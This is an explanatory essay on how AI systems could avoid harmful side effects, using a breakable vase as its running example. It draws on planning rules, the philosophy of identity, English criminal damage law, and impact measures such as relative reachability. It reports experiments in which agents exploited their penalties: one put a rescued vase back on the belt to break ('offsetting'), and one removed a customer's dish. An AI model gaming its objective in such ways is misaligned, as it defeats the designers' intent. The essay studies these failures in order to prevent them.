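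"Mended after any break" is a *liveness property*, which requires a good thing to happen eventually. Without a deadline, the robot can leave the shards in a drawer for years and not violate the rule at any particular moment, because it might still glue them tomorrow. If it grinds the shards to powder, no robot could then obey the rule, but even this doesn't violate it at any particular moment, because the formal definition considers every conceivable continuation, including one in which the powder turns back into a vase. A deadline such as "within a week" solves this, because anyone can check on the eighth day whether the robot has missed it.

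The two kinds of rule also give the robot different incentives. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per move and gluing the vase takes 10 moves. The designer can subtract 20 points if the vase ever breaks, subtract 20 points if it is in pieces at the end, or do both. Here, a glued vase doesn't count as in pieces.

| Penalty | Points lost: break it and leave it | Points lost: break it and glue it | Detours the robot will take | After an accident |
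|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 if it ever breaks | 20 | 30 | Up to 19 extra moves | Leaves the shards |
| 20 if in pieces at the end | 20 | 10 | Up to 9 extra moves | Glues the vase |
| Both | 40 | 30 | Up to 29 extra moves | Glues the vase |

With only the penalty for breaking, the robot avoids the vase but has no reason to mend it after an accident. The robot does mend the vase if it has only the penalty at the end, but it will also break the vase and glue it back together when the detour is long. An owner probably wants the robot both to avoid the vase and to mend it after an accident, and only the combined penalty gives it a reason to do both.

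### How a tidy planner treats the glued vase

Weld and Etzioni's restore rule has the same weakness as the penalty at the end, and their method for following it makes the weakness worse. The planner first finds a way to reach the goal without considering tidiness. It then adds a "cleanup" goal for each restore condition that the plan has made false.

Suppose intact(v) falls under restore and no dont-disturb rule protects the vase. In the first phase, the planner may choose the route through the vase. In the second, it adds intact(v) as a cleanup goal and looks for an action that would make it true. If the programmer listed intact(v) among the effects of gluing, the robot glues the vase and satisfies the rule. Otherwise, the planner finds no suitable action, abandons that cleanup goal and moves on to the next without going back to choose the detour.

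Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that their method can fail like this when the planner picks an action that makes a mess nothing can clean up. They considered letting the planner go back and change its first choice, but warned that this could force it to search every way of reaching the goal. The problem never came up in the cases they examined. They explain that most actions in a kitchen or a file system are easy to reverse. For example, a robot can close a drawer it has opened. Breaking a vase is an exception, so restore works better for the vase's position than for its condition.

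The programmer who lists the effects of gluing also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether a glued vase is intact. To decide sensibly, the programmer needs to know what a repair restores.

### What glue and gold recover

Under the American Institute for Conservation's guidelines, conservators who fill in a missing part should document the work, make it reversible and leave it detectable by common methods of examination. A repair that nobody could detect would therefore be bad practice, even if it looked perfect, but it would earn the highest score for a robot judged only on the vase's final appearance.

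Conservators also often prefer an adhesive weaker than the ceramic, so that a later knock opens the old joint instead of making a new break. They commonly use an acrylic resin that dissolves in acetone, which lets a later conservator take the vase apart and redo the repair. A vase repaired this way may look right on a shelf but be unsafe to fill with water. A vase glued with household epoxy is more likely to hold water, but the repair is much harder to undo.

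In kintsugi, a Japanese method of repair, the repairer joins the pieces with lacquer and covers the seams with powdered gold so that the break stands out. People can use a bowl repaired this way again, but they can easily tell it from one that never broke.

| | Museum repair | Household epoxy | Kintsugi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Mostly recovered | Mostly recovered | Mostly recovered |
| Holding water | Often unwise | Usually recovered | Usually recovered |
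| Original strength | Not the aim | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Original surface | Fine seams | Visible seams | Gold seams |
| Easy to undo | Yes | No | No |
| Never having broken | Lost | Lost | Lost |

A single fluent intact(v) can take only one value for a whole column. A designer could instead use separate fluents for the vase's shape, its ability to hold water and its never having broken. Repair can bring back the shape and the ability to hold water, so those two could fall under restore, but only dont-disturb makes sense for never having broken.

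The choice of fluents also affects how the robot repairs the vase. If the robot only has to make the vase hold water by the time the owner gets home, it will probably choose the fastest waterproof glue. A conservator might then find the glued vase harder to repair properly than the clean shards would have been.

### A copy in the same place

If the robot replaces the broken vase with another from the same factory, the owner has a vase that holds water, has no seams and has never broken, but it is a different vase. Philosophers distinguish *qualitative identity*, which is having the same features, from *numerical identity*, which is being the very same thing. The replacement is qualitatively identical to the original, or nearly so, but not numerically identical.

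The argument from the notched vase also applies to a replaced vase, with little change. If the original and the copy have the same entries in the robot's model, no test based only on those entries can determine which one belonged to the owner. A planner that gives the copy a new name will still record that the original is gone. But if the model identifies "the hall vase" only as a white vase on the hall table, it will treat the copy as the same vase.

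The best-known puzzle about numerical identity is the Ship of Theseus. Plutarch wrote that the Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing its old planks as they decayed, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it remained the same ship. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes added that if somebody kept all the old planks and later reassembled them in the same order, there would be two ships, each with a claim to be the original.

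A robot could gradually replace a vase that its owner has glued together from twelve pieces. Each year, the robot replaces one piece with a new one of the same shape and keeps the old piece in a cupboard. After twelve years, it glues the old pieces together. There are now two vases, one that has stood on the hall table the whole time and one that contains all the original clay.

The owner's vase is the one on the table if a thing lasts by keeping its form through gradual changes, and the one from the cupboard if the original parts matter most. Roderick Chisholm argued that, strictly speaking, nothing can lose a part and remain the same thing. A chipped vase would then be a different object from the original vase, though Chisholm accepted that people call it the same vase in a looser sense.

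Objects that can be taken apart raise the further question of whether they exist while they are in pieces. When a watchmaker lays out the parts of a watch on a bench, some people would say that the watch still exists. Others would say that it stopped existing and will exist again when the watchmaker puts it back together. The second answer implies that the same thing can exist during two separate periods, which some philosophers reject.

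The table applies the main positions to the vase. Under the theory of temporal parts, which David Lewis and others defended, an object extends through time as a road extends through space, with a different part, or stage, at each moment. The last row covers the just-matter theory.

| What makes it the same vase | All shards on the floor | The glued vase | The copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its form continues without a gap | The vase has gone | A new vase made of old clay | Another vase |
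| The same parts return to the same arrangement | The vase has gone for now | The original, existing again | Another vase |
| The same parts exist, joined or not | The original, in pieces | The original, reassembled | Another vase |
| Its stages belong to one connected history | A later stage of that history | A still later stage | A stage of another history |
| Only the matter counts | The same clay, rearranged | The same clay, rearranged again | Different clay |

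The positions disagree about the shards and the glued vase, but none of them implies that the copy is the original. A designer can therefore write a rule against secret replacement without first solving the Ship of Theseus. Whether the shards or the glued vase count as the same vase is less certain, so it is safer to name what should survive, such as the pieces or the shape, than to require that "the same vase" still exist.

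A copy can still satisfy a rule about a role rather than a particular object. "The hall vase" might mean whichever vase stands in the hall, as "the president" means whoever holds the office. A hotel that keeps a vase in every room probably means it that way. The philosopher Nelson Goodman drew a related distinction between paintings, where an exact copy is still a forgery, and poems, where any correctly spelled copy is the poem itself. A factory vase on sale is like the poem, because each vase is an equally genuine example of the design. It becomes more like the painting if the owner's grandmother once carried it across an ocean, because a copy would not have that history.

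A robot that has to protect one particular vase needs a way to recognise it. Two vases from the same mould will have different specks and bubbles in the glaze, so a close photograph from the robot's first day in the house could show whether the vase on the table is still the one the owner bought. These manufacturing differences also make a factory twin an unreliable baseline for judging damage.

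## Intact for what purpose, and for whom

A robot knocks a small chip off the rim of an old vase. The owner's brother fills it with tulips and hardly notices. A dealer would have to point out the chip to buyers and lower the price, and a collector looking for a perfect example would no longer want the vase. All three may know exactly how the chip got there and still disagree about whether the vase is intact, because they want it for different things, so a record of its past doesn't settle the question.

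A designer could write the purpose into the rule, so that intact(v, p) means vase v still serves purpose p as well as it did before the robot touched it. The chipped vase can then be intact for holding flowers but damaged for sale. The table gives plausible losses for three owners: a florist who needs something to put flowers in, a shopkeeper who sells new vases, and someone who inherited the vase from their grandmother.

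| What the robot does | Florist | Shopkeeper | Grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Causes an unseen crack | Nothing yet | Some of the price, if a buyer finds it | Little |
| 2. Chips the rim | Nothing | Some of the price | Little |
| 3. Leaves all the shards on the floor | Everything | Everything | A good deal |
| 4. Grinds the shards to powder | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| 5. Glues the vase so that it holds water | Nothing | Most of the price | Some |
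| 6. Substitutes an identical vase | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

The shopkeeper prefers the replacement to the glued vase, and the grandchild prefers the glued vase. A single damage score has to rank one above the other, so it is wrong for one of these two owners. Changing the weight β doesn't help, because β multiplies both scores and doesn't change their order. The designer has to know which kind of owner the robot works for.

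### Kinds, functions and faults

Listing every owner's purposes would be a lot of work, so a designer might hope to use the purpose that vases have in general. Philosophers have several theories of how an artefact gets its function. On Ruth Millikan's account, a thing's *proper function* is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that led people to keep copying them. Potters keep making vases because earlier vases held flowers. A leaking vase therefore still has the function of holding flowers in water, but it malfunctions because it can't.

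Robert Cummins instead defined a function as the contribution a thing makes to what some larger system can do. A heavy vase that keeps a door open functions as a doorstop, whatever the potter intended. This definition suits improvised uses, but critics object that it leaves little room for malfunction. A vase that no longer holds water contributes nothing to a flower arrangement, so by this definition it seems to have lost its function rather than failed at it.

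Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas connect functions to *use plans*, which are sequences of steps for using an object to reach a goal. The usual plan for a vase is to fill it with water and put in the flowers. The owner who wants a lamp plans instead to run a cable through the base and fit a bulb on top. A hole in the base ruins the vase for the first plan but is necessary for the second.

Function helps a designer rank damage, but it can't replace the idea of damage, because a vase can come out of the kiln faulty without having been damaged. Whether a vase is faulty also depends on what kind of vase we take it to be. An unglazed vase that seeps is faulty as a vase for fresh flowers but sound if the potter made it for dried ones.

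The UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* also distinguishes between the usual purposes of a kind of goods and the purpose of a particular buyer. Goods must meet the standard that a reasonable person would consider satisfactory, given their description, price and other circumstances. That can include fitness for all the purposes "for which goods of that kind are usually supplied", as well as appearance, finish and freedom from minor defects. Under a separate section, if a customer tells the shop that she wants to turn a vase into a lamp, and relies on the shop's judgement, the vase must be reasonably fit for that, even though people don't usually buy vases to make lamps.

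The Dispute Resolution Ombudsman's *Minor defects* notes that dents, scratches and blemishes will often breach the requirement of satisfactory quality, since the customer chose and paid for a particular appearance. A chip can therefore make a new vase defective even if the vase holds water. But if the seller points out the chip before the sale, the customer can't later claim that it breaches that requirement. The potter's notch is even less likely to count as a defect, because the vase is described as having a notched rim.

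A robot could similarly assume, unless its owner has told it otherwise, that a vase is for the usual purposes of vases, including looking good. One commenter on Turner's whitelisting proposal suggested a similar rule, under which a robot may handle certain objects but must keep them in working order. The robot could move a book, for example, but not make it illegible or put it out of reach. Turner replied that working out what each object is for is a much bigger task than avoiding unfamiliar changes to it.

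### Four cases of criminal damage

English courts have long had to decide whether a mark, stain or missing part counts as damage. The *Criminal Damage Act 1971* makes it an offence to destroy or damage another person's property, intentionally or recklessly and without lawful excuse, but it doesn't define "damage". According to *Criminal Damage*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, the word covers permanent or temporary physical harm and "permanent or temporary impairment of value or usefulness".

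That wording comes from *Morphitis v Salmon*. The High Court of Australia's *Grajewski v Director of Public Prosecutions (NSW)* (2019), which reviews the English cases, describes what happened. Morphitis took apart a barrier across an access road and carried off a scaffold clip and a scaffold bar. The appeal court set aside his conviction for damaging the clip and the bar. The judge thought a charge of damaging the barrier could have succeeded, because removing a part had made the barrier useless. Case Judgments' short case note, *Morphitis v Salmon*, adds that the bar was scratched, but this didn't count as damage because it affected neither the bar's value nor its use.

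The same problem arises with a jar and its lid. If a robot throws away the lid, the jar is undamaged, but the owner no longer has a jar with a lid. A model with one fluent for the jar and another for the lid would record the jar as intact and the lid as gone. It would need a third fluent to represent whether the pair is intact.

In *Hardman v Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset Constabulary*, the defendants painted silhouettes on a pavement in water-soluble paint. According to Case Judgments, rain would have washed the paint away within days, but the local council paid workers to remove it first. The defendants appealed against their convictions, arguing that they had done no permanent damage, and lost.

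Lawyers explain the result in different ways. E-Law Resources' *Hardman v Chief Constable of Avon* attributes it to the expense of restoring the pavement. The majority in the High Court of Australia pointed to the altered surface, and doubted that the paint had affected how the pavement worked. The difference would matter to a robot that leaves a muddy handprint on a vase. If an altered surface is enough, the handprint is damage straight away, but if damage depends on the cost of cleaning, the robot can't know whether it has damaged the vase until the owner decides whether to clean it.

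But a stain doesn't always count as damage. In *A (a juvenile) v R*, the Kent Crown Court quashed the conviction of a young person who had spat on the back of a police officer's raincoat, because a wipe with a damp cloth would have left no trace. The court added that spit could damage a satin wedding dress by leaving a mark, and that even a garment that only needed dry-cleaning might count as damaged. Similarly, tea wipes off a glazed vase but can stain bare, porous clay, so a robot can't judge whether a splash did damage without knowing what it landed on.

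In *R v Whiteley*, the defendant had broken into a computer system and altered the data on its discs. He argued that he had affected only information, which isn't tangible property. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction. Although nobody could see the change, he had rearranged magnetic particles that formed part of the tangible discs, and this had made the discs less valuable or useful "to the owner". The *Criminal Damage Act 1971* now excludes changes to a computer's contents unless they impair its physical condition, but the reasoning still bears on the hairline crack, because it implies that an invisible change can be damage if it makes the vase less useful to its owner.

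### Useless but unaltered

A robot could also make a vase useless without altering it, by locking it in a cupboard and losing the key. The High Court of Australia decided a similar question under a New South Wales law that closely follows the English Act. A protester named Grajewski climbed a machine that loads coal onto ships and locked himself to it, and the operators kept it shut down for about two hours to avoid hurting him. Four of the five judges held that he had not damaged the loader, because nothing he did altered its physical integrity. They explained that letting the air out of a tyre damages it, but fitting a wheel clamp doesn't unless the clamp alters the tyre.

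The majority read the English cases the same way, as each involving some physical alteration, however slight, temporary or invisible. Nettle J dissented. He thought it enough to interfere physically with a thing in a way that affects how it functions, and he relied partly on a case in which the defendants had dumped 30 lorry-loads of soil and rubble on a cleared building site. The Australian decision doesn't bind English courts, but it shows that "impairment of usefulness" leaves open whether damage requires physical alteration. On the majority's view, the vase in the locked cupboard is undamaged, even though its owner can't use it.

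Outside criminal law, judges have gone further. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Kerrie Ann Fraser* (2008), a decision of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, Simpson J discussed a dispute about frozen scallops. A carrier had let them get too warm, so their owner could no longer export them. The judge in that dispute, Green CJ, held that the scallops were damaged. He added that food might arguably be damaged without any physical change, for example if someone handled it in a way that broke the religious dietary laws of its destination country.

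Simpson J accepted this broad view for contracts and insurance but not for crimes. If the robot burns the only letter showing that the collector's vase belonged to a famous painter, the clay is unchanged but the vase may lose most of its market value. An insurer might have to treat that loss as damage to the vase, but a criminal court probably would not, although the robot has certainly destroyed the letter.

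### Who may drill the vase

An owner who drills a vase to make a lamp leaves the same hole as a robot that drills it unasked. English law distinguishes the two cases mainly by ownership and consent. The basic offence in the *Criminal Damage Act 1971* covers only property "belonging to another", so owners may drill vases that are theirs alone. But the Act treats property as belonging to anyone who has control of it or a proprietary right in it. If two sisters inherit a vase together and one drills it without asking, she may have damaged property that also belongs to the other.

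Someone who drills another person's vase has a lawful excuse if they honestly believed that the owner would have consented to the damage, had the owner known of it and its circumstances. Under the Act, this belief doesn't have to be justified. The Court of Appeal considered the scope of the defence in *Attorney General's Reference on a Point of Law (No. 1 of 2023)* (2024).

A designer can split the rule into two parts, one describing the change to the vase and the other recording who agreed to it. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb has only the first part, so a robot that follows it refuses to drill a hole in the vase even when the owner asks. With the second part added, the robot could drill the hole for the owner and refuse a visitor.

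The legal test of belief would be too lenient for a robot, though. It would excuse a robot for turning every vase in the house into a lamp if the robot had learned, wrongly but very confidently, that people like lamps. A designer would do better to require an actual instruction before any change the robot can't reverse, and both sisters' agreement if they own the vase together.

Courts also have to value damage, and in doing so they partly set aside the owner's point of view. The value helps determine which court can try a case, with a threshold of £5,000. The Crown Prosecution Service gives it as the cost of a replacement on the open market if the property is beyond repair, and otherwise as the cost of repair or replacement, whichever is less. The grandmother's vase and its factory twin might therefore both be valued at £30. Sentencing guidelines, however, allow for damage that matters beyond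 its financial value.

Since June 2022, the £5,000 threshold hasn't applied to damage to memorials, and the definition of a memorial includes movable objects left at one to commemorate someone. A cheap vase of flowers left at a war memorial can therefore fall under a different rule from the same vase on a hall table.

### Three buckets of water

AI safety researchers have argued about whether a robot can avoid harmful side effects without knowing anything about what people value. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) describes a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge, and its mix of salts differs slightly from the pool's. If the robot takes the fastest route, it goes straight through the pool and kicks the bucket in.

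Armstrong's question is whether the robot can reverse the kick. If people care only about having roughly the right amount of water, it can simply dip the bucket back into the pool. If they care about the exact balance of salts, restoring the water takes a lot of difficult work. If they care about the very same molecules, nobody can restore it. Armstrong gives three versions of the story to match:

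- The bucket contains plain water.
- Someone has carefully balanced the salts for an industrial process.
- The water comes from the last bath that the speaker's adored husband took before he died.

From this, Armstrong concludes that no measure of low impact can work without some information about human preferences. The argument has five steps:

1. Almost every action changes something that nobody can restore exactly.
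2. A robot that avoided every change which might be a great loss by somebody's standards could do nothing at all, so it has to disregard some changes.
3. Kicking the bucket is sometimes forbidden, sometimes allowed and sometimes required.
4. Only human preferences distinguish these cases.
5. A measure that handles all of them correctly must therefore include some human preferences.

The second step explains why the robot can't rely on caution. It could walk around one bucket just in case, but the same caution applied everywhere would stop it from doing anything. It must be willing to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the contents and kicking it is useful, and Armstrong points out that "don't care" and "useful" are both human judgements.

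The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. In the comments, Donald Hobson replied that the industrial water differs from plain water in its consequences. If someone will later pour the water into a nuclear reactor that explodes when the salts are wrong, a robot can predict the explosion without knowing what anyone values. Hobson suggested that the robot should avoid actions that it knows will affect large amounts of energy. Under this rule, it could shuffle a pack of cards, but it couldn't twitch its elbow if it had calculated that the twitch would cause a hurricane.

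This works for the reactor, but not for the bath water. Spilling the water releases no energy and stops no machine, and only the widow loses anything. Armstrong replied to Hobson that people's ideas of "similar enough" vary too much to match any physical measure. Someone who just needs a liquid would accept purple alcohol in place of the water, while the widow would accept no substitute. Similarly, the florist would accept a replacement vase, but the grandchild would not.

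Armstrong says a measure of impact needs "some but not all" of people's preferences, because people with very different values can agree that an action has little impact.

### Weights and the cost of a refill

Krakovna replied that a designer can give the robot the missing information in two ways. First, the designer can set the weight of the penalty relative to the reward for the task. If there is a fire at the far end of the pool, a low weight lets the robot kick the bucket to get there in time. Second, the designer can assign weights to the states that the robot could still reach, or to the goals it could still achieve. A state in which the widow still has her husband's bath water could receive a very high weight. Krakovna added that a robot might infer such preferences from the way people have arranged their surroundings.

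Krakovna therefore thought that an impact measure could use some information about human preferences, rather than being *value-agnostic*, as long as it needed less than a robot that learns everything people want. Armstrong replied that they were then in full agreement. On AXRP in 2021, Krakovna went a little further and said that an impact measure probably couldn't be both value-agnostic and useful, although she wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example. She also thought it might help to keep the impact penalty as a separate part of the reward, because people could then inspect it more easily.

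Michael Cohen defended the value-agnostic approach in a comment on attainable utility preservation, Turner's method of penalising an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of auxiliary goals. Cohen argued that for most goals, a bucket refilled with the same mixture is as good as the original, so the loss from kicking it is roughly the cost of the refill. The method would then protect an expensive mixture more than a cheap one, without any information about human preferences. Cohen was very unsure whether the method behaves in this intuitive way.

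The table compares these proposals with illustrative numbers. Walking around the bucket takes four extra moves at 1 point each, so the robot kicks it if the penalty for doing so is below 4 points.

| Penalty for the kick | Plain water | Industrial water | Husband's bath water |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same low penalty for any bucket | 2: kicks | 2: kicks | 2: kicks |
| The same high penalty for any bucket | 10: walks around | 10: walks around | 10: walks around |
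| The cost of a refill | 1: kicks | 30: walks around | 1: kicks |
| Weights based on what people care about | 0: kicks | 30: walks around | 100: walks around |

Cohen's proposal distinguishes plain water from industrial water, which a uniform penalty cannot do. It fails for the bath water because it averages over many possible goals, and so few of them depend on those particular molecules that the widow's goal gets almost no weight. For vases, it would protect a rare glaze that is hard to reproduce but not the grandmother's factory vase, which the robot could replace for £30.

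### Turner's case against measuring the state

Turner thought Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly. He agreed that it is very hard to look at the world and infer what it would mean for people to be "minimally impacted", but he denied that attainable utility preservation was trying to do that. An agent that looked reasonably far ahead would walk around the bucket anyway, because kicking it would change how well the agent could pursue most goals. In Turner's view, the point of limiting impact is to stop an agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want, not to ensure that it can put particular molecules back.

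Turner later developed this into a general argument that impact is not primarily about the state of the world. On his account, an event has a large impact on someone if it greatly changes how well that person can get what they want. He offers several considerations in support:

- If something rearranged stars that nobody could ever reach, the state of the universe would change enormously, but it wouldn't matter to us.
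- Losing one's keys, failing an important exam or being stuck in a locked room can matter a great deal, although no object has turned into another kind of object.
- A bonus of $20,000 would feel just as important to someone who had no idea what anything in the world was made of.

Turner accepts that the second consideration counts against his own whitelisting method, which measured changes in objects' classes. He came to see the popularity of vase examples as a symptom of the mistaken view, and avoided them early in his later series of posts.

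Turner's account fits the chipped vase well. The florist can still display tulips in it, but the dealer can't get the old price and the collector no longer has a perfect example. The account also explains why drilling the vase benefits an owner who wants a lamp. But the argument rests largely on people's intuitions about what feels important. A designer also still can't ignore the state of the world altogether, because Turner accepts that something physical has to change before an event can matter, and that a description of the world must at least be able to represent what people care about.

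Krakovna made a similar point in the discussion of the bucket. Attainable utility preservation may give the same result under every description of the world that captures what people want, but a designer with no information about their preferences can't be sure of having chosen such a description. For example, a model that records only whether the bucket is full or empty gives the same penalty for spilling tap water as for spilling the widow's bath water. Armstrong and Turner both praised this as a summary of Armstrong's objection.

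They still disagreed about how much the objection matters. Turner saw no real risk in a robot that never kicks the bucket, and said they disagreed more deeply about what an impact measure needs to do. Armstrong replied that kicking the bucket, or doing something like it, is sometimes necessary. Turner's position is reasonable for a robot that only has to cross a room, but a robot that washes the vases needs to know which ones the owner would most mind seeing chipped.

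## Side-effect measures that never mention intactness

Several research groups have tried to limit a robot's side effects without telling it what its owner values. Their formulas have no term for vases or damage. Each formula compares the world after the robot acts with a baseline, based on the features of the two states, the states the robot can still reach, or how well it could still pursue other goals.

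### Distance between two states

The simplest measure is state distance, which Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 and called "very naive". The penalty is d(sₜ, s₀), the distance between the present state and the starting state. They left open how to measure that distance. One way is to add up the changes in every recorded feature:

d(sₜ, s₀) = Σⱼ wⱼ |xⱼ(sₜ) − xⱼ(s₀)|

where xⱼ is the value of feature j and wⱼ is its weight. Suppose a model records whether the vase holds water (1 or 0), how much of its outline is present (from 0 to 1) and whether it has never broken (1 or 0), each with a weight of 1. A chip that removes 2% of the outline then scores 0.02, a heap of shards scores 3 and a neatly glued vase scores 1. If the designer leaves out the third feature, the glued vase scores 0.

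Amodei and colleagues raised a different problem, that a robot with this penalty would try to stop other people from changing things, as a whitelisting robot does. Their survey reports no experiment, but Krakovna and colleagues tested for the problem in a 2018 paper, using a gridworld sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the robot can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, two of their three penalties led the robot to take the dish.

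The usual remedy is to use the other baseline, in which the robot has done nothing. The customer eats the dish in both versions, so the robot isn't penalized for leaving it on the belt. But doing nothing isn't always harmless. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box.

### What the robot can still reach

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, asks how many possible states the robot has put out of reach. It builds on an older idea, *unreachability*, which asks only whether the robot can get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In the undiscounted version, R is 1 if the robot can certainly get from x to y eventually, however long it takes, and 0 if it can't. The two measures are then

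unreachability: d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

relative reachability: d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

where s′ₜ is the baseline, S is the set of all states in the model and |S| is the number of them. The second formula goes through every state and counts those that the robot could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now. It then divides by the total number of states. The "max" means that a state the robot has newly brought within reach can't cancel out one it has lost.

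Krakovna and colleagues compared these measures in the box gridworld of Leike and colleagues, where the robot has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. Either way, the robot can't restore the exact starting state, because moving the box back leaves the robot on the wrong side of it. Unreachability therefore gives both routes the maximum penalty of 1, and the robot took the shorter one, pushing the box into the corner. Relative reachability gives the corner a larger penalty because a box stuck there makes many more states unreachable, so the robot pushed the box sideways.

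Their vase experiment tested the choice of baseline. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the robot receives 50 points for taking it off. A robot with no penalty scored 0.98, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. When the penalty was discounted relative reachability (a version that also counts how long it takes to reach each state) and the baseline was never having acted, the score fell to 0. The robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, and every moment it stayed whole counted as a deviation.

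Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. They avoid it with a *stepwise* baseline, which compares the robot's latest action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot gets at most one penalty per change, at the time it makes the change. To detect that a vase will break later, the method also predicts what would happen if the robot stopped acting.

### Four conditions of one vase

None of these gridworlds includes a chipped or a glued vase, but the formula is easy to apply to them by hand. Suppose the model has four states: whole, chipped, shards and glued. Grazing a whole vase chips it, smashing turns any vase into shards, and glue turns shards into a glued vase. From each state, the robot can reach the following:

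- from whole: all four states;
- from chipped: chipped, shards and glued;
- from shards: shards and glued;
- from glued: glued and shards.

If the baseline is the whole vase, a robot that chips it can no longer reach "whole", so the penalty is 1/4. A robot that smashes it can no longer reach "whole" or "chipped", so the penalty is 2/4. Gluing the shards restores neither state, so the penalty stays at 2/4. Unreachability instead gives a penalty of 1 in all three cases, so a robot that has already chipped the rim gets no further penalty for smashing the vase.

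Relative reachability penalizes chipping a vase less than smashing it, without anyone having to define either. It also protects a vase that was chipped at the start, because smashing it makes the chipped state unreachable, which adds a penalty of 1/4. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb would not protect that vase if "intact" meant free of any damage.

The measure also gives the robot no reason to destroy the remains, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether there is still a vase in the room. If "powder" is a fifth state, which the robot can produce from shards but can't turn back, the penalty is 2/5 for smashing the vase and rises to 4/5 if the robot grinds up the shards. Throwing the shards away would also raise the penalty, if the model records that the robot can't get them back.

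The equal penalties for shards and a glued vase are less satisfactory. The robot can turn either into the other, so it can reach the same states from both. The weights Krakovna proposed in the debate about the bucket of water wouldn't help, because no set of weights can produce different penalties when the reachable states are the same. After an accident, this penalty gives the robot no reason to glue the vase back together. State distance does, because the glued vase scored 1 and the shards scored 3.

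### Merging and splitting the states

The penalties of 1/4 and 2/4 depend on how the programmer divided the vase's possible conditions into states. Suppose the programmer counts a glued vase as whole, so that glued and never-broken vases share one state. The robot can then get from the shards to "whole" by gluing them, and from there to "chipped" by grazing the glued vase. Every state is still reachable after the vase is smashed, so the penalty for smashing it is 0. The penalty for chipping it is also 0, because the robot could smash the chipped vase and glue it back together.

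Undiscounted reachability depends only on what the robot could do, so a robot that could glue the vase back together gets no penalty for leaving the shards on the floor. A robot that could instead buy an identical vase also gets no penalty, if the model gives the copy the same state as the original.

Splitting a state also changes the penalty. Suppose the programmer replaces "shards" with 1,000 arrangements of the pieces, and the robot can get from any arrangement to any other. Smashing the vase still makes only "whole" and "chipped" unreachable, but there are now 1,003 states, so the penalty is 2/1,003, or about 0.002. With β at 100, this lowers the penalty for smashing the vase from 50 points to 0.2, so a robot that loses 1 point per move would smash it to save a single move.

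This result requires that the robot can turn any arrangement into any other. If it has no glue and can't move the pieces, it can't get from one arrangement to any of the other 999. Smashing the vase then puts 1,001 of the 1,003 states out of reach, and the penalty is almost 1.

The next table includes the opposite split, in which the model records 1,000 positions for a whole vase but none for a damaged one. The robot can move a whole vase freely among those positions.

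| States in the model | Chipped | Shards | Glued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, chipped, shards, glued | 1/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| The same, with powder added | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| "Glued" merged with "whole" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Shards" split into 1,000 arrangements | 1/1,003 | 2/1,003 | 2/1,003 |
| "Whole" split into 1,000 positions | 1,000/1,003 | 1,001/1,003 | 1,001/1,003 |

In the last row, the penalty for chipping the vase is nearly as large as the penalty for smashing it, even though the vase and its owner are the same in every row. Dividing by |S| gives every state an equal share of the penalty, so a programmer who describes one condition in more detail gives it more influence, probably without meaning to.

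Schimpf and Fluri explain the measure in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* by saying that breaking a vase puts "all states that require an intact vase" out of reach. The formula contains no such phrase, but whoever builds the model has to decide which states those are. If a state with a glued vase counts as one of them, the measure does not penalize smashing the vase.

Schimpf and Fluri also object that the method assumes the robot can observe the whole state of its environment. If the robot couldn't see a hairline crack, the penalty would miss it. They support their objections with argument, not experiments. Krakovna and colleagues themselves consider the exact calculation impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld, because it compares every pair of states. A vase described by 1,000 patches, each damaged or undamaged, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

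They suggest using a set of representative states instead. If a designer chose one heap of shards to represent all 1,000 arrangements, the penalty would be 2/4 again. But the designer would then have to decide whether a glued vase needs its own representative.

### What discounting changes

The discounted version of reachability counts a state for less if it takes longer to reach. If the shortest route from x to y takes N steps, R(x; y) is γᴺ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Krakovna and colleagues used 0.99. In the model with four states, where each action takes one step, a chip still costs 1/4. Smashing costs

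(1 + γ)/4 = 0.4975

which is almost the same as before, and so does the glued vase.

Discounting matters more when the programmer has treated "glued" and "whole" as the same state. The robot can still return to "whole" from the shards, but gluing them takes a step, so the penalty is (1 − γ²)/3, or about 0.007, instead of 0. If gluing takes 50 steps, the penalty rises to about 0.26. A slow repair or a slow replacement therefore counts as greater damage than a quick one.

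Discounting is a sensible refinement for the florist, who can't use the vase while the robot mends it. It doesn't help the grandchild, for whom an identical vase from the shop next door is no better than one from across the country, even though discounting gives the nearer one a lower penalty.

Discounting can also discourage repair. With the stepwise baseline, the robot compares gluing the shards with leaving them alone. After gluing them, it would need an extra step to get back to a heap of shards, so in the four-state model it receives a tiny penalty of (1 − γ)/4, or 0.0025, for mending the vase.

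Krakovna and colleagues also describe a version for large models, in which the robot gets partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. If the closest state it can reach is a distance δ from the target, reachability is e^(−δ). Suppose the glued vase lies at the same distance δ from both "whole" and "chipped", and the shards lie further away. The penalty for smashing the vase is then about 0.05 if δ = 0.1, and about 0.48 if δ = 3. The designer has to put a number on how similar a glued vase is to a whole one, instead of deciding whether they are the same.

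### How well other goals could go

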